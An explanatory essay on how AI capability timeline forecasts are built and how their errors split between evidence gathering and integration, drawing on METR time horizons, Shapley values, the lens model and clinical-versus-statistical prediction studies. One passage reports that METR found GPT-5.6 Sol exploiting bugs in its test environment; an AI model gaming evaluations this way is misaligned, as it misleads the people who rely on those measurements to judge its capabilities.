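# Forecasting AI capability timelines: gathering evidence and integrating it into estimates

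## The two stages of an AI capability forecast

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when AI will first reach a *milestone*, a specified ability such as writing software without help or doing any desk job as well as a good professional. Companies and governments use such forecasts to decide how soon they need safeguards, laws or data centres. Forecasters usually give a *timeline estimate*, a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches the milestone, because a single year would not show how unsure they are.

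Producing an AI capability forecast takes two kinds of work. *Evidence gathering* is finding, selecting and reading the facts that bear on the question. *Integration* is weighting those facts and combining them, with prior beliefs and some model of how AI progresses, into a probability or a distribution over dates. A forecaster can miss the crucial measurement, or can find it and infer the wrong date from it. These failures have different remedies, but it may be hard to tell which one occurred.

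### Pinning down the question

A forecaster asked when an AI system will do a month of software work unaided has to define the question before she looks up any evidence. She must decide whether the work would take a month for an engineer who knows the code or for a competent engineer who is new to it, and whether the system has to succeed every time or half the time. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, his survey of forecasters' reactions to recent news, complains that people who argue about "timelines" are often talking about different milestones.

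*Elicitation* is the way someone words a question and records the answer, and it can introduce an error even when the forecaster's facts and reasoning are sound. For example, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It then asked for the year this would happen, assuming it does. The median expert answered 80% and 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These dates are conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100, so a person who answers exactly 80% and 2050 gives a 40% chance by 2050 (50% of 80%). A headline that reads "even odds of AGI by 2050" would misreport that person's view.

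### What she finds in late 2026

A forecaster's *evidence file* is everything she has in view when she makes her estimate. Much of it will be benchmark scores, which are results on fixed sets of problems. Scores are easy to compare until the best models approach 100%, when someone publishes a harder test and the series starts again. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced one such test, covering eleven fields from chip design to law, on which the best model scores 12%. That 12% has no obvious equivalent on an older test. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* raises a deeper worry that a higher score shows that one model is better than another but not how much better. If that is right, no one can tell from a benchmark alone whether progress is speeding up.

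Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that the series can last longer than any single test. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. But the index still measures performance on tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including the two at the top of the index, real tasks from Epoch's office. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

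Compute and revenue are more indirect evidence of capability. Forecasters track training compute because past capability gains came with increases in it. Revenue reflects what customers will pay for, so it is hard to inflate by tuning a model to a test. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew about tenfold a year for several years. But revenue also rises when a company moves computers from training models to serving customers, so it is a loose guide to capability.

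Developers also report on their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates varied widely by type of task, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

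METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that AI assistance now probably accounts for most of the speed-up. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the strongest internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. Those answers came from informal polls and interviews, and the sixfold gap between reported productivity and the speed-up in scores is a reason to rely on the scores.

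METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Both claims could be true, because spending covers more than training compute.

### METR's time horizon

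The measurement that does most of the work in timeline arguments is also METR's. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% *time horizon*: the length of task, in the time a skilled human takes, that a model completes half the time. METR starts by timing people with relevant expertise on a suite of software and research tasks. It runs each model about eight times on every task, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

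P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 50% success. The 80% horizon is stricter and therefore shorter. The 2025 paper estimated o3's 50% horizon at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

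By the spring of 2026, METR's task suite had too few long tasks to measure the leading models reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable, and METR gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview only a lower bound of "at least 16 hours". Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* counts five tasks, out of 228, that take a person 16 hours or more.

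METR has also revised its published values. In March 2026 it corrected a modelling error, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, as it explained in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so if horizons double every four months, it delays forecast dates by only five or six weeks.

Errors in the human times could be bigger. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final estimates. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The slope could be wrong too if METR happened to time stronger people on the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested.

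I'd be careful about extending the trend line, because equal increases in human task time may not be equal increases in difficulty for AI. METR's model assumes a straight-line relation between the two. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, let the relation curve and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten, so a steady doubling of the time horizon need not mean steady progress in capability.

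A model's measured time horizon also depends on how cheating is scored. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it found the model exploiting bugs in the test environment more often than any public model METR had run in the same setup. According to Metavert, the model's horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those runs are excluded, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR does not endorse any of these estimates. At a four-month doubling time, the gap between the lowest and the highest equals a year and a half of progress.

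METR has since moved towards longer and less tidy tasks. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) used five tasks, including a speed contest in training a small language model. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the first suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

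### From the file to a distribution

The forecaster then has to turn this evidence into dates. The crudest method is to extend the trend line. A working month is about 167 hours, 3.4 doublings up from 16 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January re-estimate on a larger task suite, gives three doubling times, depending on where the fit begins.

| Years in the fit | Doubling time | Time from 16 to 167 hours | Date, counting from April 2026 |
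|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days | 22 months | early 2028 |
| 2023 onward | 131 days | 15 months | mid-2027 |
| 2024 onward | 89 days | 10 months | early 2027 |

(These fits predate the March correction, which would slow the recent ones a little.)

If her milestone requires 80% success, she has to start from Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, and the fastest and slowest dates become late summer 2027 and spring 2029. She has also assumed that METR's tasks represent real work. Naam compares them with figures from inside the companies and gets 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment in the models' favour, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from the benchmarks are 41 and 33 times higher. Part of the gap arises because METR's times are those of a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist in the particular code may be up to ten times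 faster. Even a tenfold adjustment leaves a factor of three or four. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies. This is a bigger problem for her forecast, because a fixed gap delays the date by a set amount, while slower growth causes a delay that increases with the distance to the milestone.

The forecaster can get a spread of dates by varying the inputs. METR did this for a one-month horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, using 10,000 random perturbations of its data. Published timeline models do the same with many more parameters. This method accounts for noise in the measurements, but not for the chance that the benchmark is a poor proxy for real work or that companies pause training. She has to allow for those by judgment. She might end up with a 30% chance that the capability arrives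 by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2029 and 85% by the end of 2035.

### Where the line between the stages blurs

A workable rule is that a step belongs to gathering if it changes the collected evidence, and to integration if it changes the estimate while the evidence stays the same. Some steps are still hard to classify.

Under this rule, deciding what to search for counts as gathering, even though the decision can depend on prior beliefs, which belong to integration. For example, someone who expects AI to speed up its own development will look for METR's report on Anthropic, while someone who thinks messy work is the obstacle will look for figures like Naam's. Classing the search as gathering is still practical because its effects show up in the file, and an experimenter can remove them by giving two forecasters the same file.

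Judging whether a source is reliable is part of integration, because it sets how much weight a fact gets. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Learning this is part of gathering, while deciding how much weight to give the 1.9 figure is part of integration, and readers of the same document decided differently. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes forecasters alarmed by it and a sceptic who wrote that it "is missing too much". Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, made only minor updates, explaining that people inside the companies had been saying as much for months. The classification is weakest when someone rejects a source before reading it, because reliability is then judged during gathering. Search engines can also filter for reliability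 by ranking weak pages low, without the forecaster knowing.

Choosing which years of data to fit is also part of integration. All three rows of the table come from one file, and choosing between them means making a claim about what causes the trend. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, for instance, accepts the fast recent rate but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) uses a sizable share of compute. A statistician might call dropping the early years data selection and count it as gathering, but that would be right only for a forecaster who had never seen those years.

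### Scoring the result

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. The forecaster's 30% for the end of 2027 will score (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if an AI system does the month of work by then, and 0.3² = 0.09 if none does. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

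*Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of twenty events she calls 70% likely, about fourteen should occur. If only nine do, she is overconfident.

Her 85% forecast for the end of 2035 will score 0.02 if a system reaches the threshold by then and 0.72 if none does. The score won't be known until 2036 unless a system gets there early. A single outcome would also reveal little about how well she forecasts, since a success would have looked like a good call even if she had said 60%. Measuring her calibration would take dozens of independent questions, but the answers to timeline questions tend to be correlated.

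Shorter forecasts do get checked. In the spring of 2026, the median expert in a Forecasting Research Institute survey expected the longest 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) reports that predictions made on 14 January for the year looked much too conservative on software engineering within weeks. A miss like that could come from out-of-date evidence or from a trend line with too shallow a slope, and the Brier score would be the same in both cases.

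## How a forecast error can be divided between the stages

An evaluator can measure the error from one stage of a forecast by replacing that stage with a better version, holding the other fixed, and seeing how much the total error shrinks. The forecast's score alone doesn't show which stage went wrong. Suppose a forecaster's date for a milestone was off by 20 months. With better evidence and her usual way of weighing it, she would have been off by 12 months, so her gathering error was 8 months. With her own evidence and a better method of integration, she would have been off by 15 months, so her integration error was 5 months.

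In symbols, L(E, I) is the error of a forecast that uses evidence file E and integration method I, and E* and I* are better versions of each:

gathering error = L(E, I) − L(E*, I)

integration error = L(E, I) − L(E, I*)

The two figures in the example add up to 13 months, not 20. Some of the other 7 months may be error that would remain after both improvements, because no file from 2026 could contain, say, an export ban imposed in 2028. The rest arises because the stages affect each other.

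Both definitions also depend on the choice of replacement. The gathering error will usually look smaller if the replacement file is one a researcher compiled from public sources in a week than if it includes a company's internal results. The method requires someone to do the same job twice, and people can't forget a file they have already read, so experimenters often compare separate groups. A formula is easier to test because anyone can rerun it with one input changed.

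### Two mistakes in one extrapolation

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR puts its 50% time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. If horizons double at a steady rate, the wait until they reach a milestone is

wait = doubling time × log₂(milestone ÷ current horizon)

METR's January fits give a doubling time of 88.6 days for models since 2024 and 196.5 days for models since 2019. The milestone could be 167 hours, a working month, or 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. Starting from 12 hours, the four combinations give these waits:

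| Doubling time | Wait for 167 hours | Wait for 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 88.6 days | 337 days | 654 days |
| 196.5 days | 746 days | 1,450 days |

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict when AI will be able to do a certain job. She uses the fast doubling time, assumes that a 167-hour horizon is enough, and expects a wait of 337 days. In fact horizons double every 196.5 days and the job needs 2,000 hours, so the wait is 1,450 days. Her forecast is about 1,114 days too early, allowing for rounding.

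This illustrative example combines a horizon from after METR's March correction with doubling times from before it. The mismatch probably matters little, because the writer Dror Poleg reports later METR fits of about 188 days for all years and 129 days since 2023, close to the January values of 196.5 and 131. Uncertainty about the starting horizon is a bigger concern. Planned Obsolescence gives the horizon's 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, a span of 3.6 doublings. At the fast rate, that span amounts to 322 days, about the same as the effect of switching from 167 to 2,000 hours.

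The share of the 1,114-day error that comes from the doubling time depends on which mistake she corrects first. If she corrects the doubling time while keeping the 167-hour milestone, the wait grows from 337 to 746 days, an increase of about 410 days, or 37% of the error. If she first corrects the milestone to 2,000 hours, correcting the doubling time then lengthens the wait from 654 to 1,450 days, an increase of 796 days, or 71% of the error. The shares differ because 167 hours is 3.8 doublings away and 2,000 hours is 7.4, so each extra day of doubling time adds 3.8 days to the wait for the first milestone and 7.4 days for the second.

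The AI Futures Project, which maintains a timelines model, published a substitution of this kind to explain why two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, had different dates for an "automated coder". The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an AI company as having one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Starting from Kokotajlo's median settings, switching to Lifland's slower doubling time (4.5 months instead of 4) moved the date from June to October 2028. Then switching to Lifland's higher estimate of the time horizon that an automated coder needs moved it to December 2029. The slower doubling time would probably have added more than four months if the higher requirement had already been in place.

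### Averaging over the orders

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way round the problem in 1953, for dividing the winnings of a coalition among its members. The *Shapley value* of an input is its average effect over every order in which the corrections could happen. With two inputs there are two orders:

doubling time: (410 + 796) ÷ 2 ≈ 603 days

milestone: (317 + 704) ÷ 2 ≈ 511 days

About 387 of the 1,114 days exist only because both inputs were wrong at once. The Shapley value splits those days equally between the inputs, which is another way to get the numbers above.

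With this method, no one has to defend one order over another, the shares add up to the whole error, and an input that never changes the answer gets a share of zero. But the equal split of the 387 days is a convention, and no data about AI could show that it is correct. Someone who thinks a forecaster should fix her milestone before looking at any trend has a reason to use that order instead.

The choice of scale is also a convention. If the error is expressed as a ratio, the order of the corrections doesn't matter, because the slower doubling time multiplies the wait by 2.2 and the harder milestone multiplies it by 1.9 in either order. Scoring can also make the division depend on order. Suppose two mistakes each take 20 points off the probability of an event that then happens, so that a forecaster says 60% instead of 100%. Her Brier score is 0.16. Correcting either mistake lowers it to 0.04,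 and then correcting the other lowers it to zero, so the first correction gets three times the credit even though the mistakes are the same size.

The division can also depend on how finely an analyst separates the inputs. If an error exists only because three inputs are all wrong, the Shapley value assigns a third of it to each. If two of those inputs belong to integration, that stage is assigned two-thirds of the error, but it would be assigned half if the analyst counted the two as one input. Real models have many more inputs. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters and METR's has 8. Dividing an error exactly among 33 inputs would require about 8.6 billion runs of the model, so an analyst would instead sample some of the orders in which the inputs can be corrected.

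Mistakes at different stages can also cancel. If the forecaster had used the fast doubling time and the 2,000-hour milestone when the slow doubling time and 167 hours were correct, she would have expected a wait of 654 days. The true wait would have been 746 days, so her error would have been only about three months. Correcting her doubling time alone would make the forecast 704 days too late, and correcting her milestone alone would make it 410 days too early. By the substitution test, each stage therefore looks better left alone, although both are badly wrong. An analyst can avoid this problem by recording the direction of each stage's effect as well as its size. Here the doubling time made the forecast 603 days too early, and the milestone made it 511 days too late.

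### Which stage the doubling time belongs to

These calculations divide the error between two inputs, which still have to be matched to stages. An error in the milestone is an integration error if the forecaster knew what the job involved but misjudged how long a horizon it required. If she answered a different question from the one asked, the error came from elicitation.

The error in the doubling time could come from either stage. Using only the years since 2024 is an integration error if she had the older data, and a gathering error if she never found it. Her forecast would be 337 days in both cases, so an analyst needs a record of what she had read to tell which error she made.

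METR's January re-estimate provides real figures for separating evidence errors from integration errors, because METR reported doubling times for both the older suite of 170 tasks and the newer one of 228. In this example, the evidence is the suite whose results the forecaster has, and the integration is her choice of which years to fit. Each wait is again how long the time horizon takes to grow from 12 to 167 hours.

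| Results in her file | Fit since 2019 | Fit since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Older suite | 195.8 days, wait of 744 | 108.9 days, wait of 414 |
| Newer suite | 196.5 days, wait of 746 | 88.6 days, wait of 337 |

The newer results change the answer by about 3 days for a forecaster who fits every year, and shorten it by 77 days for one who fits only the years since 2024. Of the 407 days between the top left and the bottom right of the table, the Shapley value assigns 37 to the evidence and 370 to the choice of years. The two long-run fits are similar partly because METR reused the older values for models from before 2023 instead of re-running them. Even so, the value of a piece of evidence can depend heavily on how the forecaster uses it.

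A forecast that Ajeya Cotra made last January is harder to classify. In Planned Obsolescence, she explains that the long-run trend implied a time horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She knew the recent trend might be faster and raised her median to 24 hours. After Opus 4.6 came out, she revised her guess to over 100 hours. Extrapolating from the previous record-holder's release at the older suite's rate since 2024 would have given about 60 hours. The measurements behind that rate were already public, so she could have made more than half of the revision, counted in doublings, by weighting old evidence differently.

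Her January weighting could still have been reasonable. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* notes that METR's original report had suggested a faster trend from 2024 based on only six data points. A substitution measures how much error a choice added to the forecast, and even a reasonable choice can add a lot.

Even the 12-hour starting point is partly the product of integration. The forecaster takes it as evidence, but it comes from the curve that METR fitted to the model's successes and failures. If the figure is wrong, the forecaster's gathering error began as METR's integration error. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on those short tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Leaving out the publicly available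 tasks lowered the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, which would add 66 days to any forecast at the fast doubling time and 145 days at the slow one.

### The lens model

Most human forecasts don't come with a formula that an analyst can rerun. The *lens model*, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed from his work on perception, lets an analyst study them statistically. As Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues explain in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, a judge has to infer something she can't observe from *cues*, which she can observe but which are only imperfectly related to it. For example, a weather forecaster infers tomorrow's temperature from today's readings.

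An analyst needs many cases in which she knows the cues, the judgment and the outcome. She fits one linear regression that predicts the outcomes from the cues and another that predicts the judgments from the same cues. Kaufmann (2009), in *Flesh on the bones*, gives the equation that links them, in the form that Tucker published in 1964:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

Suppose the judge predicts the time horizons of fifty unreleased models from their training compute and benchmark scores. The terms are then:

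- r, or *achievement*, is the correlation between her predictions and the horizons that METR later measures.
- Re, *environmental predictability*, is the correlation between the measured horizons and the best linear prediction of them from the cues.
- Rs, *consistency*, is the correlation between her predictions and the linear rule that best describes how she uses the cues.
- G, *knowledge*, is the correlation between the outputs of the two regressions. It is high when her rule and the best rule rank the models in much the same way.
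- C is the correlation between the parts of the outcomes and of her predictions that the regressions leave unexplained. It is positive if she notices something useful that a linear rule misses, such as a threshold in compute, or uses a good cue that the analyst didn't record.

With G = 0.9, Re = 0.8, Rs = 0.7 and C = 0, her accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. Applying her rule with perfect consistency (Rs = 1) would raise it to 0.72. Better cues, with Re = 0.9, would raise it only to 0.567 if her consistency stayed the same. On these numbers, she should work on her consistency before looking for more evidence.

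The comparison is slightly uneven because it sets a perfect score on one term against a modest gain on the other. The terms multiply, so a 10% improvement in any of them raises accuracy by 10%, and the best one to work on depends on how much each can still improve and how much effort that takes. Multiplication also brings back the order problem, because better cues add 0.063 when she is inconsistent and 0.09 when she is perfectly consistent. When C is zero, her accuracy can't exceed Re, however well she uses the cues.

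Improving the cues may change G and Rs as well as Re, which makes it difficult to treat Re as the score for gathering and G and Rs as the scores for integration. Kaufmann cites studies in which judges were less consistent when the outcome was harder to predict, and one in which G fell as the number of cues grew. If extra cues raised Re from 0.8 to 0.9 but lowered G from 0.9 to 0.8, accuracy would stay at 0.504. But if a more predictable task made the forecaster more consistent, better cues would improve accuracy by more than the rise in Re alone. In *Effects of improved information on the components of skill in weather forecasting*, Stewart, Heideman and colleagues (1992) studied this question with weather forecasters.

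Another difficulty is that Rs combines two kinds of inconsistency. A judge may give different answers on different days because she read the cues differently, which is a gathering problem, or because she read them the same way but weighed them differently, which is an integration problem.

### Seven components and the data they require

*Seven components of judgmental forecasting skill* (Stewart and Lusk, 1994) separates these two kinds of inconsistency. It also replaces the correlation with a skill score, because a correlation can't detect a constant error. For example, if a forecaster's predicted dates are all exactly five years too late, their correlation with the actual dates is still 1.

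The skill score compares a forecaster's mean squared error with that of someone who always forecasts the average outcome. It can be written as

skill = r² − (r − s_f/s_o)² − ((f̄ − ō)/s_o)²

where f̄ and ō are the average forecast and the average outcome, and s_f and s_o are their standard deviations. The second term is *conditional bias*: her forecasts vary too much or too little, given how accurate they are. The last term is *unconditional bias*: her forecasts are too high or too low on average. Stewart and Lusk's other five components concern r. Estimating each of the seven takes different data, and for AI timelines some of those data hardly exist.

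| Component | Data needed to estimate it | Data for AI timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental predictability: how far the true conditions determine the outcome | Outcomes and accurate values of those conditions, for many cases | Time horizons for a few dozen models; very few outcomes for long-range milestones |
| Fidelity of the information system: how closely the available cues match the true conditions | Repeated or better measurements of the same cues | Good for METR's task times; poor for companies' reports about themselves |
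| Match between environment and forecaster: whether she weights the cues as the world does | Cues, forecasts and outcomes for the same cases | Short-range forecasts and outcomes, usually without a record of the cues |
| Reliability of information acquisition: whether she reads the same material the same way each time | Her readings of the same material on several occasions | Surveys don't normally collect these |
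| Reliability of information processing: whether the same reading leads her to the same forecast | Repeated forecasts from identical readings | Surveys don't normally collect these |
| Conditional bias | The spread of forecasts and outcomes, and their correlation | Short-range questions only |
| Unconditional bias | The average forecast and the average outcome | Short-range questions only |

The best data are on fidelity. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by skilled people fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. The guesses matter most for the longest tasks, because METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January suite that take eight hours or more. To estimate the effect of this noise, METR added artificial noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated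 back to a noise-free value. On average, removing the noise would cut the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though METR warns against relying on those numbers.

Environmental predictability is much harder to estimate. The January suite covers 11 models that set a record when they came out. A regression of those 11 horizons on five cues that were pure noise would on average still account for half the variation, which corresponds to an Re of about 0.7. Real cues such as compute, revenue and benchmark scores all rise over time, as horizons do, so any of them would appear to predict horizons very well, even if it would stop doing so once the trends separated.

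Cues that move together also make it hard to tell a good weighting from a bad one. In simulations Thomas Stewart described in a newsletter of the Brunswik Society (1994), a judge who weighted three cues equally did poorly when the outcome depended on their product and the cues were uncorrelated. Even a small correlation between the cues brought G close to 1. A forecaster who relies on compute and one who relies on revenue could therefore both have a high G over the past decade, yet disagree by years if spending stalled while customers kept paying.

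Complete data are rare even in weather forecasting, where outcomes arrive every day. Stewart called his data set unique because his team had recovered the forecasts, the weather and the cues behind the forecasts, but the team could still analyse only some of the components.

The two reliability components would be easier to study because researchers wouldn't have to wait for a milestone. A researcher could give forecasters the same file twice, some weeks apart, and ask them each time to record the evidence in it and the date they infer. If a forecaster records a 12-hour horizon both times but moves her date from 2028 to 2030, the inconsistency is in her processing. If she records 12 hours the first time and 20 the second, the inconsistency is in her acquisition.

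Repetition would still not reveal a misreading that a forecaster makes every time. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) warns that a time horizon is not the length of time an AI can work independently. A forecaster who believes it is will read the chart the same way every time, so her acquisition will look perfectly reliable. To catch the mistake, the researcher would have to ask her what she thinks a time horizon means.

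## Experiments that control what forecasters know

If two forecasters receive the same evidence file and still arrive at different dates, they must have read or weighed it differently. Psychologists have used this idea for decades to compare professionals with formulas. Their experiments, which involve judgments about patients, students and storms, show how much accuracy people lose when they combine facts they already have.

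### The same data for judge and formula

The psychologist Paul Meehl established the basic rules for this research in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He distinguished clinical prediction, in which a professional judges each case, from statistical prediction, in which a formula or a table of past results gives the answer. His main rule, as *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) explains, was that both methods must use exactly the same data. Otherwise a psychiatrist who has interviewed the patient might beat the formula because of something the patient told her. Meehl also wanted researchers to test a formula on new cases, since anyone can tune a formula to fit known outcomes.

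Comparing two forecasting methods on the same data measures integration error, because only the way of combining the evidence differs. Dawes and colleagues describe a study in which loan officers used financial information on 60 firms to predict which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right 74% of the time and a statistical method given the same information was right 82% of the time, so the officers' integration error relative to that method was eight percentage points.

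In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) report that Meehl had earlier found about 20 comparisons of judges with formulas. The formula was at least as accurate in all of them, after a later correction changed the clinicians' only win to a tie. By 1996, there were 136 studies to draw on. Grove and Meehl counted a win only when the gap was equivalent to about ten percentage points, such as 60% correct against 50%. The formula won in 64 studies, the clinicians won in 8, and the two were roughly even in the other 64.

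Most of those studies broke Meehl's rule by giving clinicians all the information in the formula and more. Dawes and colleagues point out that such a study is conclusive only if the clinician does worse than the formula. If she does better, she may have weighed the evidence better or just had more of it. For example, intensive-care doctors predicted outcomes better than a scoring system called APACHE-II, but they had examined the patients. A later version, APACHE-III, predicted survival better than doctors did.

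The same caution applies to people who work at AI companies. If they forecast the next model's time horizon better than an outsider who extends METR's trend line, the reason may be that they have already used the model. A worse forecast than the outsider's would mean they used their extra information poorly.

### Human observation as an input

In a 1966 review, Jack Sawyer separated how data are collected from how they are combined. The data can come from a person's observations, such as an interviewer's, or from an instrument, such as a written test. Either a person or a formula can then combine them. He concluded that formulas combined data better than people did, however the data had been collected, and that clinicians could contribute most by supplying observations for a formula to use.

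In a study of Hodgkin's disease, which was then fatal, pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features and also rated each slide's overall severity. Dawes and colleagues report that the overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, while a formula that combined the same pathologists' nine ratings predicted survival modestly. The pathologists' feature ratings therefore contained useful information that their overall ratings lost. Some of the loss may come from elicitation, because the researchers asked about severity but scored the answers against survival time.

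Even vague impressions can be useful inputs. In 1941 Wittman built a scale to predict how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock therapy. It combined 30 ratings from patients' histories and psychiatric examinations, some as speculative as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" character. Going by Grove and Meehl's figures for 343 patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatric staff about 45%. The staff probably had an advantage, because the treatment's results were also judged at a staff meeting.

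In studies like these, the researcher chooses where gathering ends and integration begins. A pathologist who rates one feature of a slide has already combined many small details. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that nearly every input to a formula involves some human coding. An AI forecaster who rates "how messy real software work is" on a five-point scale would also be combining many details into one rating.

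### Judges against models of themselves

Fitting a formula normally requires known outcomes, which forecasters of AI milestones don't have. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, tested a method that needs only the judge's own past judgments. He used data from 29 clinical psychologists, who had each rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic based on the patients' scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. Hospitals and clinics had diagnosed every patient as either psychotic or neurotic.

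For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear regression that predicted her ratings from the 11 scores. This model of the judge used no information about the diagnoses. He then checked both the ratings and the model's predictions against the diagnoses.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Model of a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
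| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Most accurate model of a psychologist | 0.43 |
| Regression fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

The models were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated in 86% of comparisons. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of comparisons.

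A regression that imitates a person's judgments can be more accurate than the person because people are inconsistent. Suppose a psychologist sees two identical profiles, one on Monday and one on Friday when she is tired, and rates the second patient as more psychotic. The scores give her no reason to rate the patients differently, so the difference can only make her less accurate. The regression avoids this error because it always gives identical profiles the same rating.

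The lens model equation shows the size of the effect. The typical psychologist's knowledge (G) was 0.68 and the environmental predictability (Re) was 0.46, so someone who applied her rule perfectly would reach 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. Her consistency (Rs) was only 0.77, which lowers this to 0.24. She gains back almost 0.05 by noticing useful patterns that a linear rule misses, which brings her close to the 0.28 that Goldberg measured. A model of the judge therefore helps only if her inconsistency lowers her accuracy by more than those patterns raise it. It didn't help the average of all 29 psychologists, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency.

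The improvement from 0.28 to 0.31 is small, given that the regression fitted to the diagnoses achieved 0.46. Most of the psychologists' integration error came from how they weighted the scores, and a model of a judge copies the judge's weights.

### Random weights and equal weights

Robyn Dawes had also believed that these models preserved the judge's sound principles and discarded her lapses. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), he decided that he had been wrong. He had asked an assistant to replace the judges' weights with random ones, keeping only the direction of each cue, so that a better test score always counted in a student's favour. The assistant generated 10,000 random models for each task. Dawes also tried weighting every cue equally. The table shows average correlations with the true outcomes.

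| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychotic or neurotic | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
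| Values assigned to drawn ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

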